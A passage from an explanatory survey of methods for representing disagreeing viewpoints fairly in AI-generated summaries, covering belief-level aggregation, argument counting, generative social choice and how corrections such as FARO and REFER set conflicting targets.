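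The program that builds the map makes mistakes, especially when an article implies a relation without stating it. It could therefore miss the suggestion that the car charge caused the fall in shop takings, which is the kind of unsupported conclusion that Grounded Monitor checks for. Favouring events that all the articles share can also leave out something important that only one newspaper has discovered.

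Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, go further and settle the combined opinion before any writing starts. A model extracts each film critic's opinion of the plot, script, performances and other aspects. A formula then finds the overall description that disagrees least with the critics, and a language model only puts it into words. GPT-5 could combine the reviews well without the formula, but weaker models could not, and the formula made results much more consistent across models. The formula also lets an auditor inspect how the system combined the reviews. However, if it simply adds up the disagreements and no rule connects the aspects, the closest description is the majority view on each aspect.

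### Reporting several positions

An answer can also leave a disagreement unresolved and report how common each view is. Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues built a system that finds the main points in a collection and counts the arguments that match each one (*Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, 2020). *Every Bite Is an Experience* (2021) applied the idea to 2,662 reviews of a hotel, listing ten positive and ten negative points with the percentage of reviews matching each. Counts are easy to check, but they include copies as if they were separate sources. They also don't show which views occur together, as in the drug reviews.

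*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that keeps each person's views together. It summarizes many people's opinions in a short list of statements, each expressing a whole viewpoint. The list must satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. With 100 people and five statements, this means it must be possible to assign 20 people to each statement without ignoring any group of 20 or more. A group is ignored if every member would give the same possible statement at least a certain rating, but rates their assigned statement below that rating.

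The algorithm looks for the statement with the highest minimum rating among its 20 strongest supporters, assigns those 20 people to it, and sets them aside. It then repeats this with the remaining people. If any 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5 out of 6, at least one of them will be assigned a statement they rate that highly. This is because all 20 are still available at the start of the round in which the first of them is assigned, so the algorithm could choose their shared statement. If it chooses a different one, everyone assigned to it, including that first member, must also rate it at least 5.

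The proof assumes perfect answers about which statement would best suit a group and how a given person would rate it. In practice, a language model has to estimate both. Fish and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, using 100 US residents' written views on abortion. Three of the resulting statements supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of hardship.

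Another 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that made the average rating highest, and 84 of the 100 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". With the same method, the figure was still 78 for five statements that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt. The largest group with a shared complaint had five people for the algorithm's list and nine for the single-prompt list, both well short of 20.

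*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If nine people hold one view and a tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would represent everyone but mislead readers about the balance of opinion. The paper's method gives the larger group 90% of the words. If the model's predicted ratings can be wrong by one level, the method's guarantee weakens by up to two levels, which is the best any algorithm can achieve.

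They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and one set of suggestions from residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They tried 100 alternative statements on each set to look for ignored groups. Between 5% and 19% of these revealed an ignored group, compared with 13% to 65% for a single prompt that included the same texts. GPT-4o supplied the ratings, so people might disagree with them. Each list took at least 9.6 million tokens of input and 31 to 65 minutes, which is far too slow for a search engine.

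Neither study tried the method on search results, but it seems well suited to the original car-charge problem. A statement that gave only the benefits would not represent any of the ten balanced articles well, so the algorithm should select one that includes the objections.

### Different targets, conflicting corrections

Each method builds in a standard, and the standards conflict. In the earlier drug example, nineteen articles repeat a company's press release and one reports a large independent trial that found no benefit. The table shows roughly how much of the answer would cover the trial if each method met its target exactly.

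| Method | Target | Space for the trial |
|---|---|---|
| FARO | Each side favoured equally often over many questions | Any amount |
| FairPO, with company and independent sources as the types | Equal coverage of each type | 50% |
| REFER | The same proportions as the sources | 5% |
| Event maps | A neutral editor's summary | Depends on the editor |
| Generative social choice with a word limit | Words in proportion to support | 5% |

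Of these targets, only the editor takes account of how good the trial was. A developer needs to weigh the evidence in some other way before applying the others to a factual question.

A correction at one step can also fail at the next. *DIVERGE* (2026) found that simply combining retrieval with prompts for diverse answers lowered quality without making the answers meaningfully more diverse. The system it proposes for open-ended questions tracks viewpoints during both the search and the writing.

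Two corrections that each work alone can create a new slant when combined. In the two-document example, FARO supplied 75% conservative documents to offset the model's liberal slant. If the developer later trains that model to represent its documents in proportion, the answers will become 75% conservative. The developer would then have to re-estimate the weights or turn FARO off.
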